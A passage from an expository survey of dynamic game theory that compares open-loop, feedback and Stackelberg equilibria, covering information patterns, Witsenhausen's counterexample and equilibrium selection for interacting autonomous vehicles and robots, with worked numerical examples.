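This result does not hold in every game. Adding uncertainty to the example, for instance, can reverse it. Suppose a random leak with mean zero changes the hazard after the first step. Agents with fixed plans cannot respond, so the leak's whole variance is added to each agent's expected cost. Agents who see the hazard remove two-thirds of it at the last step, so only 2/9 of the variance is added to theirs. Feedback then gives both agents a lower expected cost if the leak's standard deviation is above about 0.11, or 11% of the initial hazard.

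Observation can also help when nothing is random. Suppose two agents share a heating system that starts at temperature 0. Agent 1 wants the temperature to end at 1, and agent 2 wants it to end at −1. Each can push it up or down at two steps, and each minimises the squared distance from its preferred final temperature plus the squares of its own pushes. With fixed plans, each pushes by 1 at both steps. The pushes cancel, and each agent's total is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. With feedback, each pushes by only 2/3 at the first step, and its total falls to about 2.44. Agent 1 pushes less at first because it knows that agent 2 will see any early advantage and push back harder, which makes an early push less useful.

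In both games, an agent that expects a reaction tomorrow makes less effort today. The lost effort would have benefited the other agent in the hazard game but would have been wasted in the heating game.

Whether more information can hurt depends on the game, according to Başar and Zhu. It can never hurt in a team that chooses its strategies to minimise the common cost, or in a zero-sum game. In a two-agent zero-sum linear-quadratic game, the open-loop and feedback patterns produce the same path if each has a unique equilibrium, according to *More Information is Not Always Better* (2025). In other games, more information can help or hurt. Başar and Zhu recall two early examples in which one agent gets better information about something random. In a model of two competing firms, the better-informed firm gains and its rival loses. In a linear-quadratic game, both agents gain, but the better-informed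 agent has a higher cost than the other, though the two are otherwise identical.

### How far apart the two equilibria can be

To measure the effect, Başar and Zhu define the "price of information", the ratio of the agents' total cost under one information pattern to their total cost under another. They calculate it for a game much like the hazard game, except that time is continuous, the game never ends, and the hazard adds to the agents' costs throughout. If the agents are identical and the hazard does not grow or shrink by itself, the exact formulas give an open-loop cost about 8% lower than the feedback cost for two agents. The gap widens with more agents and approaches 29%. These formulas contradict Başar and Zhu's conclusion that feedback does better with only two agents, which they drew from an approximation intended for large populations.

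Open-loop equilibria are often easier to compute than feedback equilibria, but engineers can safely use them as a substitute only if the two are close. Some studies have found that they are, while others have found large differences. Chiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *To What Extent do Open-loop and Feedback Nash Equilibria Diverge*, look for the conditions that determine whether the gap is small or large. They study linear-quadratic games in which each agent moves only its own part of the state, as cars do, although its cost may depend on where the others are.

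Suppose two agents drive cars along a line, at positions x₁ and x₂, and agent 1 wants to be close to agent 2. Agent 1's cost contains (x₁ − x₂)² = x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + x₂². Under open-loop play, agent 2's path is fixed, so agent 1 can treat x₂² as a constant. Under feedback play, agent 2 reacts to where agent 1 goes, so agent 1 can influence x₂, and the x₂² term gives it a reason to do so.

Chiu and colleagues use this observation to test whether the feedback and open-loop equilibria follow the same path. In the matrix that describes agent i's state costs, they keep the rows belonging to agent i's own state and set the others to zero. They prove that the feedback equations for this modified game produce the open-loop equilibrium of the original one. So if the modification does not change the feedback gains, the two equilibria follow the same path from every initial state. If it does, the size of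 the removed part gives an upper bound on the difference between the gains at each step.

The bound is computed backwards from the last step and gets looser toward the first. It rests on an estimate of how much the feedback gains change when the costs change slightly. Chiu and colleagues tested this estimate on a game with two agents and ten steps, and found it almost exact near the end but clearly too high near the start. This is a practical weakness because a vehicle that replans at every step carries out only the first action of each plan.

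The hazard game also fits this description if we assign half of the initial hazard to each agent and let each agent's actions change only its own half. Each agent then cares about the other's half exactly as much as its own, so the difference between the two equilibria is unsurprising.

### Two kinds of racing driver

*Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames* (Rowold, Langmann and colleagues, 2024) compares the two equilibria in simulated car races. On a straight track, a car with a top speed of 30 metres per second starts 50 metres ahead of one with a top speed of 40. Each car's cost function rewards its own progress and penalises the other's progress, jerky driving, leaving the track and coming too close to the other car. The planning algorithm, iLQGames, repeatedly approximates the race by a linear-quadratic game around its current guess of both cars'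 paths. It can solve that game for either equilibrium, so the rest of the planner stays the same in the comparison.

A third planner, used as a baseline, predicts that the other car will continue straight ahead at constant speed, then chooses the best path given that prediction. Rowold and colleagues call this approach sequential.

They ran 260 simulations for each pairing of planners, with random starting positions across the track. They recorded how long the faster car took to overtake and get 20 metres ahead, and how often the cars collided. The results when both cars gave the same weight to avoiding a collision were:

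| Leading car's planner | Sequential car behind | Open-loop car behind | Feedback car behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 8.20 s, 10.77% collisions | 7.08 s, 9.62% | 6.88 s, 12.74% |
| Open-loop | 8.60 s, 0.38% | 7.86 s, 0.00% | 7.20 s, 10.55% |
| Feedback | 8.81 s, 0.39% | 7.62 s, 1.94% | 7.14 s, 0.00% |

The cars never collided when both used the same equilibrium, because each then behaved as the other expected. When an open-loop car led and a feedback car followed, they collided in 10.55% of the runs, about as often as two cars that did no game-theoretic reasoning. When the feedback car led instead, they collided in 1.94%. In these races, a car that computes an equilibrium is safe mainly if the other car has computed the same one, and nothing ensures that on a public road.

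Rowold and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a tenfold higher penalty for near-collisions on the rear car, reasoning that the car behind has the better view and so more responsibility. This almost eliminated collisions between mismatched cars, which fell to 0.39% and zero. Against a sequential car, an open-loop leader delayed overtaking until 10.90 seconds on average, and a feedback leader until 14.42 seconds. In one example, the open-loop leader gave way, while the feedback leader moved across and blocked, forcing the car behind to brake. Blocking helps the leader only if the other driver responds to it, and an open-loop plan doesn't account for that response. Blocking was also more dangerous, as the feedback leader had collisions in 6.72% of runs, compared with 0.39% for the open-loop leader.

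The paper does not recommend either equilibrium for racing in general, and two cars on a straight track are a narrow test. Both cars could see each other throughout the race and replanned as it went on. "Open-loop" here describes what a planner assumed about the other car's future reactions, not what its sensors could detect.

### A vehicle hidden by an obstacle

Drivers on ordinary roads sometimes lose sight of one another. For example, a driver may want to overtake a slow truck that hides an oncoming car. Neither driver can react to the other until the first pulls out. Modelling the whole encounter with feedback play would assume that the drivers can see through the truck, while modelling it all with open-loop play would assume that they never see each other.

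*Game-theoretic Occlusion-Aware Motion Planning* (Gupta and Fridovich-Keil, 2023) combines the two patterns by having agents play open-loop while they are hidden from each other and feedback while they are visible. For a linear-quadratic game in which the hidden periods are known in advance, the method solves the last period first and uses the resulting cost-to-go as the final cost of the period before it. A driver who cannot see the oncoming car can therefore plan for when the two drivers will see each other.

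On a real road, the hidden periods depend on where the cars go. The algorithm therefore starts with a guess of everyone's path and works out when the vehicles would be hidden. It then solves an approximate game with those periods, moves the paths slightly towards the solution, and repeats.

In the truck example, the car overtook successfully in all 75 ten-second simulations. The feedback solution produced the most aggressive overtaking and the open-loop solution the most cautious, with the combined solution in between. In a second scenario, a parked bus hid two cars from each other as they approached an intersection, and they would have collided if neither had changed speed. The algorithm converged in all 94 runs, and in the example shown, one car sped up and crossed before the other arrived.

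Gupta and Fridovich-Keil point out that their method assumes that either all the agents can see each other or none can, and that every agent knows how many others there are. The second assumption matters more for safety, because a car hidden behind a truck is more dangerous when the driver does not know it is there. Their agents also know the state when the view is blocked, so the driver already knows the position and speed of the car that becomes hidden. An earlier method by Zixu Zhang and Jaime Fisac is more cautious because it treats the hidden vehicle as an opponent in a zero-sum game, but Gupta and Fridovich-Keil say that it handles only two agents and that its computing time grows exponentially.

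### When some agents see more than others

A framework that Janani S K and colleagues published in 2026 eases the first limitation. It lets each agent observe a different subset of the others, and the subset may change from step to step. One agent may observe another that does not observe it. The framework treats each agent's decision at each step as a separate optimisation problem and links these problems in a network.

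Every problem has a link to the same agent's problem at the next step. If agent i observes agent j, there is also a link from agent j's current problem to agent i's next one. The link runs in this direction because agent j must account for how its action will affect what agent i does next. Agent i's current action has no such effect on agent j if agent j cannot see it. For linear-quadratic games, solving the conditions for a minimum at every point in the network together gives equations like the Riccati recursions of the previous section. The result is the feedback equilibrium if there are links in both directions between all agents, and the open-loop equilibrium if there are no links between agents.

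In the hazard game, an agent that observes nothing can end up with a lower loss than one that observes the hazard. Suppose agent 2 has a gauge that it can read after the first step, agent 1 has none, and both know this. At the second step, agent 2 will remove half of whatever it expects to remain after agent 1's planned action. Agent 1 therefore removes only 1/9 at the first step and 2/9 at the second. Because agent 1 will not see the result of agent 2's first action, agent 2 cannot influence agent 1 and removes 2/9 at each step. The remaining hazard is 2/9. Agent 1's loss is 1/9, or about 0.111, and agent 2's is 4/27, or about 0.148.

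The agent with the gauge does worse than the agent without one, and worse than if neither had one. If both have gauges, each has a cost of 0.130, so agent 1 would also do worse by getting one. In this game, each agent is better off without a gauge, whether or not the other has one, as long as the other knows it has none. The agent benefits because the other cannot then count on it to clean up.

Janani S K and colleagues illustrate longer chains with three agents and three steps. Agent 1 observes agent 2, who observes agent 3, who observes agent 1. When agent 1 chooses its first action, it has to consider how agent 3 will react at the second and third steps. It must also consider how agent 2 will react at the third step. Agent 2 never observes agent 1, but it will have seen agent 3's reaction by then, because influence passes along one link of the chain per step.

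The framework still requires that every agent know from the start who will see whom and when, and that every observation be exact. Two cars on opposite sides of a truck meet neither condition, because they can't know in advance when they will see each other and their sensors are imperfect.

### Guessing what the others have seen

Suppose now that each agent has its own noisy measurement and cannot share it. Each agent then has to estimate both the state and what the others have measured, since their actions depend on their measurements.

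The one-step hazard game is simple enough to solve in this form. Let the hazard x be a random deviation from a safe level, with mean 0 and variance 1. Each agent i reads yᵢ, which is x plus an independent error that also has variance 1, with both drawn from normal distributions. Agent 1's best estimate of the hazard is y₁/2, and if it ignored agent 2, it would remove half of that, or y₁/4. But agent 2 will remove something too. Agent 1's best estimate of agent 2's reading is also y₁/2, so if it expects agent 2 to remove y₂/4, it should reduce its own effort by y₁/16. Agent 2 will make the same correction, so agent 1 should add back y₁/64, and so on. The terms add up to

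1/4 − 1/16 + 1/64 − … = 1/5,

and in equilibrium each agent i chooses uᵢ = −yᵢ/5.

An agent might instead use the rule for a hazard that everyone can see, uᵢ = −x/3, with its own estimate in place of x. It would then choose −yᵢ/6, which is too little, because it would be assuming that the other agent has the same estimate and will act on it. The other agent's reading may have been quite different.

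Here each agent has only one reading, and every guess in the endless chain of guesses about guesses is a multiple of it, so the chain reduces to one number. With several steps, this simplification generally fails. To predict the next hazard, agent 1 has to estimate what agent 2 has just done, which depended on a reading agent 1 never saw. Agent 1's next reading gives it information about both the new hazard and agent 2's old reading, so it revises its estimates of both, and agent 2 does the same.

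A lone agent in a linear problem with normally distributed noise can summarise all its readings in a single estimate of the state, which it updates with a standard procedure called a Kalman filter. In the game, agent 1 must estimate both the state and agent 2's estimate. That second estimate depends on agent 2's estimate of agent 1's estimate, and every further level adds more variables to track. The agents may lose something at whatever level they stop. An optimal strategy may then need the whole history of readings, which grows at every step, or a summary with infinitely many components.

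### Witsenhausen's counterexample

This difficulty arises even when agents share a goal. Hans Witsenhausen showed this in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (1968) with a team of two agents who each act once.

We can describe his problem in terms of the hazard. The initial hazard x(0) is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The first agent sees it exactly and adds u₁, but its effort is costly. The second agent can act for free, but it sees the new hazard, x(1) = x(0) + u₁, only through noise of variance 1. It then adds u₂. The team wants to minimise the expected value of

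k²u₁² + (x(1) + u₂)².

If the second agent also knew x(0), the first agent would do nothing, the second would remove the whole hazard, and the cost would be zero. A single agent acting twice would do the same, since it would remember x(0).

Without that shared memory, the first agent has to do some of the work itself or make the hazard easier for the second agent to estimate. With σ = 5 and k = 0.2, the lowest cost the agents can achieve if both use linear rules is about 0.96. Suppose instead that the first agent moves every positive hazard to 5 and every negative hazard to −5. The second agent then has to distinguish only two values, which are ten standard deviations of the noise apart, so it almost never makes a mistake. The cost falls to about 0.40, nearly all of it from the first agent's effort.

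The first agent therefore uses its action both to change the hazard and to send a message to the second agent. A linear rule is far from optimal in Witsenhausen's problem, so the search for good strategies has to cover rules of any shape. Control theorists had a strong reason to expect a linear solution, because the problem has linear dynamics, quadratic costs and normally distributed noise. Under those conditions, a linear rule is optimal for a single agent that remembers its observations. In a game, agents can also use their actions as messages, and an agent may have a reason to mislead the others.

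### Cases that remain solvable

The chain of guesses disappears if the agents pool their observations, because they then all have the same estimate of the state and the same uncertainty about it. They can work backwards from the last step as before, using this shared belief in place of the state. Pooling observations and past actions one step late is also enough. Each agent's only private information is then its latest reading, so in the linear-quadratic case with normally distributed noise, each step resembles the one-step example above.

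When agents cannot communicate, researchers usually limit the kinds of strategy they consider. *Multi-Robot Coordination via Stochastic Dynamic Games with Strategic Decentralized Sparse Estimation* (Qiu, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of robots, such as NASA's planned lunar rovers, that must coordinate with limited energy. Before the mission, the robots share a model, all the strategies and the rules for updating estimates. During the mission, each robot receives only its own noisy observations. Qiu and colleagues write that finding an exact equilibrium for this setting is an open problem.

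The method relies on two simplifications. First, each strategy must be affine, meaning the action is a constant plus a multiple of the robot's own estimate of the state. Second, each robot predicts the others' actions by assuming they share its estimate, which ends the chain of guesses at the first level. That assumption is usually false, so the robots' predictions are wrong, and one robot's error affects the errors of all the others. The method tracks these errors and accounts for them when choosing strategies. It calculates the errors forwards in time and the strategies backwards, and because each calculation depends on the other's result, it has to alternate between them.

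In tasks such as flying in formation and navigating around each other, the method reduced the robots' average cost by up to 40% compared with strategies designed for perfect observation. Those strategies have the same flaw as that of the agent above that removed a sixth of its reading when it should have removed a fifth. Qiu and colleagues also let each robot ignore the measurements that matter least to its actions. In the best case, the robots used 79% fewer measurements, and their cost rose by 4%.

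Qiu and colleagues look for a limited kind of equilibrium, in which no robot can gain by making a small change to its strategy at one step, as long as the new strategy is also affine. A check of this kind would miss both Witsenhausen's two-valued rule and an overtaking driver's decision to edge out from behind the truck just to be seen, because neither is affine.

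## Why can one game have many equilibria, and which should count?

Even if every agent sees the current state, a game can have several Nash equilibria, so knowing what each agent observes is not always enough to predict what the agents will do. One reason is that an agent's cost depends only on the path the game takes, so what its strategy prescribes in a state that never arises does not affect its cost. That prescription can still influence the other agents, who have to consider what would happen if they moved the game into that state.

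### A commitment that is never tested

Starr and Ho illustrated this in 1969 with a small game, which de Zeeuw sets out in full. Two agents simultaneously choose action 0 or 1 at each of two stages. Their first actions determine which of three states they face at the second stage. Each pair of numbers below gives agent 1's cost, then agent 2's.

| Actions of agents 1 and 2 | First stage | Leads to | Second stage, state 1 | Second stage, state 2 | Second stage, state 3 |
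|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2, 2 | State 2 | 5, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| 0, 1 | 2, 2 | State 3 | 2, 3 | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| 1, 0 | −1, 1 | State 1 | 4, 1 | 2, 4 | 4, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 5, 0 | State 2 | 1, 4 | 0, 3 | 0, 2 |

We work backwards from the second stage, where the game in each state has one equilibrium. The equilibrium is (1, 0) in state 1, with costs (4, 1); (1, 1) in state 2, with costs (0, 3); and (0, 0) in state 3, with costs (2, 2). Adding these to the first-stage costs gives the four rows totals of (2, 5), (4, 4), (3, 2) and (5, 3). The only equilibrium is the one with totals (4, 4), where agent 1 starts with 0 and agent 2 with 1, and both then choose 0 in state 3. These strategies are subgame-perfect because they remain an equilibrium in every state.

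Both agents would prefer total costs of (3, 2), which they would reach by choosing (1, 0) twice. But agent 1 could reduce its total to 2 by starting with action 0, which would lead to state 2, where its equilibrium cost is 0. Agent 2 can deter this by committing to action 0 in state 2. Agent 1's cost there would then be 2 whatever it did, for a total of 4, so it prefers the total of 3.

The costs (3, 2) are therefore Nash equilibrium costs, but they depend on a commitment that agent 2 would not want to keep. In state 2, action 1 always costs agent 2 exactly 1 less than action 0. The commitment works only if agent 1 believes it, in which case the game never reaches state 2.

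De Zeeuw finds three equilibria when strategies can depend on the current state:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Costs | Subgame-perfect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | Always 0 | 3, 2 | No |
| 0, then 1 in state 2 or 0 in state 3 | 1, then 0 in either state | 4, 4 | No |
| 0, then 1 in state 2 or 0 in state 3 | 1, then 1 in state 2 or 0 in state 3 | 4, 4 | Yes |

The last two follow the same path and differ only in what agent 2 would do in state 2. The first is also the open-loop equilibrium. De Zeeuw writes that it is not subgame-perfect because (1, 0) is not an equilibrium in states 1 and 2, but "states 1 and 2" appears to be a misprint for "states 2 and 3". The cost tables show that (1, 0) is the equilibrium in state 1, while in state 3 agent 1 could reduce its cost from 4 to 2 by switching to 0.

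De Zeeuw doubts that agents who can see the state would follow their original plans without reconsidering them, or expect each other to. This is a good reason to prefer the subgame-perfect equilibrium, even though both agents do worse in it. He adds that the open-loop equilibrium remains relevant if observing the state and reconsidering are costly.

### Many rules for the same path

With continuous actions, a game can have infinitely many equilibria of this kind. Başar showed this with a two-stage linear-quadratic game in *A Counterexample in Linear-Quadratic Games* (1974). The hazard game becomes a version of Başar's game if agent 2 acts only at the first step. The hazard starts at 1, and each agent's cost is still the square of the final hazard plus the squares of its own actions.

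Once agent 1 sees the hazard x(1), its best last action is −x(1)/2. Suppose that it announces a different rule:

u₁(1) = −x(1)/2 + q(x(1) − x̂).

Here x̂ is the hazard both agents expect after the first step, and q is any nonnegative number. If both act as expected, then x(1) = x̂, so the extra term is zero and agent 1 takes its best action. The rule therefore leaves agent 1 no worse off, whatever the value of q.

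However, q does affect agent 2's choice. If agent 2 leaves one extra unit of hazard at the first step, the final hazard rises by 1/2 + q units, so its best action is −(1/2 + q)x(2). Each of agent 1's actions is still −x(2). Adding up the actions gives x(2) = 2/(7 + 2q), so each value of q gives a different equilibrium.

| q | Each of agent 1's actions | Agent 2's action | Hazard left | Agent 1's cost | Agent 2's cost |
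|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2/7 | −1/7 | 2/7 | 0.245 | 0.102 |
| 1/2 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 0.188 | 0.125 |
| 1 | −2/9 | −1/3 | 2/9 | 0.148 | 0.160 |
| 10 | −2/27 | −7/9 | 2/27 | 0.016 | 0.610 |

With q = 0, agent 1 always takes its best last action, so the equilibrium is subgame-perfect. With q = 1/2, the terms in x(1) cancel and agent 1 takes the same action whatever it sees, which gives the open-loop equilibrium. When q is above 1/2, the rule becomes a threat to make the hazard worse if agent 2 does too little. With q = 10, agent 1 would respond to an unexpected 0.01 of hazard by adding another 0.095. Agent 2 avoids this by doing most of the hazard reduction itself. Başar notes that as agent 1's reaction becomes stronger, its cost falls towards zero at agent 2's expense.

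Agent 1 needs memory if the initial hazard can vary, because x̂ depends on x(0). An agent that knows both x(0) and x(1) can describe the same path by many rules, and each rule implies a different response to a deviation. The game can therefore have many equilibria, which Başar calls informational non-uniqueness.

In Başar's own family of equilibria, the extra term is a multiple of x(1)² − x̂², so the rule is nonlinear even though the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic. According to Başar, three 1971 publications had claimed that linear-quadratic games have only linear equilibria. He wrote in 1974 that non-uniqueness was "a serious threat to the validity of the existing results in the literature".

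*Properties of Nash Solutions of a Two-Stage Nonzero-Sum Game* shows that in a two-stage quadratic game where both agents have dynamic information, the equilibrium costs are unique only if the game is equivalent to a team problem or a zero-sum game. The hazard example shows why a team is an exception. Suppose agent 2's cost also includes the square of agent 1's last action. Agent 1's best last action is then also best for agent 2, so a small change in it has almost no effect on agent 2's cost. The threat therefore no longer affects agent 2's choice, and every value of q leads to the same path.

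### Removing empty threats with noise

Başar's remedy was to add a small random disturbance to the state at every step, with some chance of moving the state anywhere. In the hazard example, a random leak with variance σ² after the first step means that x(1) almost never equals x̂. Agent 1 then has to carry out its threat, and a rule with q above zero raises its expected cost by 2q²σ². For any σ above zero, only q = 0 remains an equilibrium. We can then let the noise shrink to zero and keep that equilibrium. In a linear-quadratic game with normally distributed, zero-mean noise, the equilibrium strategies do not depend on the size of the noise.

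Reinhard Selten proposed a similar idea in a 1975 paper on what he called perfectness. He assumed that agents occasionally make mistakes, so every decision point has some chance of being reached and each agent needs a sensible action for it. Başar notes that he and Selten submitted their papers within a month of each other in 1974.

Empty threats can remain despite noise in the state if agents can also see each other's past actions. Başar (1978) pointed out that equilibria are then non-unique again and can be nonlinear. A leak can make the hazard unexpectedly high, but it cannot make agent 2 choose an unexpected action. Agent 1 can therefore base its threat on agent 2's action instead of the hazard, and will never have to carry it out.

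The remedy also assumes that empty threats should be removed, but an agent that could commit to a rule in advance would benefit from having many of them to choose from.

### Several subgame-perfect equilibria

Ruling out empty threats does not always leave a single equilibrium. A game that never ends has no last step to work backwards from. De Zeeuw explains that the equation for the value function is then a differential equation without a boundary condition, which can have a family of solutions. *Stability of Feedback Solutions for Infinite Horizon Noncooperative Differential Games* shows that two-agent linear-quadratic games with discounting and a one-dimensional state typically have either one feedback equilibrium or infinitely many.

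De Zeeuw's main example is international pollution. Each country i chooses its emissions yᵢ, which add to a shared stock of pollution s, and a fraction δ of the stock decays per unit of time:

ds/dt = Σᵢ yᵢ − δs.

He writes the problem in terms of benefits, but we can restate it as a cost. At each moment, country i pays

½(β − yᵢ)² + ½γs²,

where β is the amount it would emit if pollution did no harm and γ measures the damage. It discounts later costs at a rate r. This is close to the hazard game, because each country bears the whole cost of its own restraint but shares the benefit.

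For two countries with β = 1, γ = 1/16, δ = 0.2 and r = 0.1, de Zeeuw's equations give these long-run levels of pollution:

| How the countries choose emissions | Long-run stock |
|---|---|
| Jointly, to minimise their total cost | 1.94 |
| Best nonlinear feedback equilibrium | 2.42 |
| Open-loop equilibrium | 3.24 |
| Linear feedback equilibrium | 3.80 |
| With no restraint | 10.00 |

The linear feedback equilibrium is worse than the open-loop one for the same reason as in the hazard game. Each country cuts its emissions by 0.083 for every extra unit of pollution it sees, so each knows the other will offset part of any extra it emits.

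According to de Zeeuw, economists generally believed for some time that feedback made things worse. Tsutsui and Mino in 1990 and Dockner and Long in 1993 changed this view by finding nonlinear feedback equilibria. In the best of these, a country's emissions near the long-run stock rise by 0.1 for every extra unit of pollution. If one country pollutes more, the other therefore does too, which discourages the first from polluting more. This works like agent 1's threat in the hazard game, but it is credible because each country's response is its best one in the new state, given the other's rule.

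The long-run stock in this equilibrium gets closer to the cooperative level as the countries become more patient. With r = 0.01, it is 1.50, and the cooperative level is 1.44. De Zeeuw compares this to the folk theorem for repeated games, under which sufficiently patient agents can sustain cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

De Zeeuw credits Rubio and Casino with pointing out that this result holds only for a certain range of initial stocks. Countries that start with less pollution than the long-run level of the best equilibrium cannot reach that level by following its rule, and neither can those that start with far too much. The result also requires all the countries to choose this equilibrium out of infinitely many, even though the linear one is the most obvious choice and the easiest to calculate.

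Nonlinear dynamics can produce several equilibria even under open-loop play. De Zeeuw describes a lake shared by several communities, where phosphorus from farming accumulates and can suddenly tip the lake from clean to polluted. For some initial phosphorus levels, one open-loop equilibrium leads to a clean lake and another to a polluted one. If the lake starts with more phosphorus than this, it stays polluted under open-loop play. The best feedback equilibrium always ends with a clean lake, but getting there can be costly. If open-loop play can also reach a clean state, the feedback equilibrium is not necessarily better overall.

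### Who has to give way?

Safety requirements are another source of multiple equilibria, even in a single-step game. Suppose two cars must open a gap of at least 1 between them. Car 1 gives way by u and car 2 by v, so they need u + v ≥ 1. Their costs are u² and v², so each wants to give way as little as possible.

If car 2 gives way by 0.7, car 1 has to give way by at least 0.3 and has no reason to do more. If car 1 gives way by 0.3, car 2 likewise has to give way by at least 0.7. The same argument works for 0.5 and 0.5, or for 0 and 1. Every split in which each car's share is between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium, so the equilibrium condition does not determine which car must yield.

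An equilibrium of this kind is called a generalised Nash equilibrium. The ordinary definition assumes that each agent has a fixed set of permissible strategies. In the generalised version, the permissible set for agent i depends on what the others do. Mohapatra and Reddy (2023), in *Generalized open-loop Nash equilibria*, write this set as Uᵢ(u₋ᵢ) and require that, for every agent i,

Jᵢ(uᵢ*, u₋ᵢ*) ≤ Jᵢ(uᵢ, u₋ᵢ*) for every uᵢ in Uᵢ(u₋ᵢ*).

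They study linear-quadratic games in which such constraints link the agents at every step and each agent commits to a plan. The maximum principle gives each agent a Lagrange multiplier for each of its constraints, in addition to its costates. The multiplier is zero unless the constraint is binding, and it measures how much the agent's objective would improve if the constraint were slightly looser. In the car example, the multipliers are 2u for car 1 and 2v for car 2. The equilibrium conditions leave the split open because they do not require these two multipliers to be equal.

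An engineer could replace the constraint with a large penalty on any shortfall in the gap. This usually gives a unique equilibrium, as in the one-step hazard game, but the car with the more cautious designer, and so the larger penalty, yields more. If both cars have the same large penalty, each gives way by about 1/2. If car 1's penalty is twice car 2's, car 1 gives way by about 2/3 and car 2 by about 1/3, however large the penalties are.

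Checking whether either car could gain by changing its plan does not help to choose between the splits either. *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses such a check, which measures the most a vehicle could gain by changing its strategy while the other keeps its own. For the two cars above, this gain is zero at every split.

### When agents choose different equilibria

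Suppose car 1 calculates the equilibrium (0.3, 0.7) and car 2 calculates (0.6, 0.4). Both calculations are correct, but car 1 gives way by 0.3 and car 2 by 0.4, so the gap is only 0.7. This violates a constraint that both cars included in their calculations.

Starr notes that all the equilibria of a two-agent zero-sum game have the same costs and are interchangeable, so if each agent picks its strategy from a different equilibrium, the result is still an equilibrium. He contrasts this with the "dating game", in which a couple would rather be together than apart, but one prefers a football game and the other a fashion show. Going together to either event is an equilibrium. If they go to different events, both are worse off.

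Vehicles and robots often face choices like this. In *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020) give the example of a robot and two people whose paths cross, where each pair has to settle on which side to pass. They warn that agents who follow different equilibria may all incur very high costs. Even if one equilibrium is best for everybody, they think it may be too optimistic to expect the other agents to find it. They propose that the robot infer which equilibrium the people are following and follow it too.

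In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026) tested two types of controller on one-tenth-scale cars at a crossing. One type calculated a Nash equilibrium. The other assigned each car the role of leader or follower, where a leader chooses first and expects the other car to respond.

| Controllers | Result with physical cars |
|---|---|
| Nash, equal distances from the crossing | Both stop and remain stopped |
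| Nash, one car 20 centimetres closer | One passes, then the other |
| One leader and one follower | The leader passes first |
| Two leaders | Collision |
| Two followers | Both stop |

In simulation, one of the two leaders yielded. Kataria and colleagues describe this outcome as safe and attribute the collision on hardware to noisy estimates of position and speed. But they report a minimum distance of 2.3 centimetres between the centres of the simulated cars, which would be a collision for model cars of this size. Incompatible roles may therefore have been enough to cause a crash without noise.

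Agents running identical software can still fail to coordinate, because some equilibria require them to do different things. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, cite reports of autonomous vehicles from the same company blocking one another at narrow intersections and in parking lots. If two vehicles running the same deterministic program meet in a symmetric situation, they both wait or both go.

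Game theorists have proposed general criteria for choosing between equilibria. Payoff dominance favours an equilibrium that is better for everyone, while risk dominance favours the one that is safer to aim for when an agent is unsure what the others will do. Neither criterion distinguishes between two equilibria that are mirror images of each other, such as car 1 going first and car 2 going first. Traffic rules such as priority to the right can settle which car goes first, but Qi and colleagues point out that a fixed rule fails if the other agent does not follow it.

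Their own method leaves the choice open until the agents meet. Each agent has a variable, called its opinion, whose sign represents one of two roles. Each agent watches how the other moves to estimate its opinion, then adjusts its own towards the complementary role. The equations make a neutral opinion unstable, so even a tiny difference between two otherwise identical agents grows until they settle on different roles.

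Qi and colleagues tested this in simulation with two robot arms that had to carry cubes across the same table. Without coordination, the arms completed the task in 3 of 20 trials. When one arm always had priority, they succeeded in only 11, partly because the other arm would keep waiting if the first was delayed. With the new method, they succeeded in all 20. The method's guarantee covers only two agents, who must share a list of acceptable joint behaviours and both be willing to carry out one of them.

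## What changes when one agent can commit first?

An agent that can bind itself in advance can use promises and threats that it would otherwise have no reason to keep, such as agent 2's commitment in the Starr–Ho game. In one model of commitment, a leader announces its strategy first and a follower then chooses its best response. *LQG Differential Stackelberg Game under Nested Observation Information Pattern* (Li, Marelli and colleagues, 2022) traces this model to the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who wrote in 1934 about markets that some firms dominate.

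Let r(γ₁) be the follower's best response to the leader's strategy γ₁. The leader chooses γ₁ to minimise

J₁(γ₁, r(γ₁)),

and the resulting pair of strategies is a Stackelberg equilibrium. Unlike an agent in a Nash equilibrium, a leader takes into account that the other's strategy depends on its own.

The two agents also need different knowledge. Cruz (1975), in *Survey of Nash and Stackelberg Equilibrium Strategies in Dynamic Games*, points out that the leader must know the follower's cost function, but the follower only needs to know the leader's strategy.

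### Leading in a single step

In the one-step hazard game, the follower's best response is u₂ = −(1 + u₁)/2, so the remaining hazard is (1 + u₁)/2. The leader therefore minimises

(1 + u₁)²/4 + u₁²,

which gives u₁ = −1/5. The follower then chooses −2/5.

| One step | Agent 1's action | Agent 2's action | Hazard left | Agent 1's cost | Agent 2's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −1/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
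| Agent 1 leads | −1/5 | −2/5 | 2/5 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The leader does less because the follower makes up half of any shortfall. This lowers the leader's cost, but it leaves more of the hazard and raises the total cost from 0.44 to 0.52.

Following can be better than leading. In a one-step version of the heating game, agent 1 wants a temperature of 1, agent 2 wants −1, and each has a cost of 2 at the Nash equilibrium. If agent 1 leads, it pushes by 0.6 instead of 1, and agent 2 responds by pushing back by 0.8 instead of 1. Both gain from the smaller effort, but the follower's cost falls to 1.28 and the leader's only to 1.80, so each would prefer the other to lead. Cruz notes that a potential leader could reveal enough information for the other agent to lead, but could not make it do so.

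If the follower always has exactly one best response, a leader that can announce any strategy, including its Nash strategy, never does worse than at the Nash equilibrium. If the follower has several best responses, the leader must make an assumption about which one the follower will choose. The controllers that Kataria and colleagues tested assume that the follower picks the best one for the leader. Staňková and De Schutter (2011), in *Stackelberg Equilibria for Discrete-Time Dynamic Games*, assume that it picks the worst one for the leader. The second assumption is safer for a vehicle, since a driver who is indifferent between braking and not braking may not brake.

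### A plan the leader would like to change

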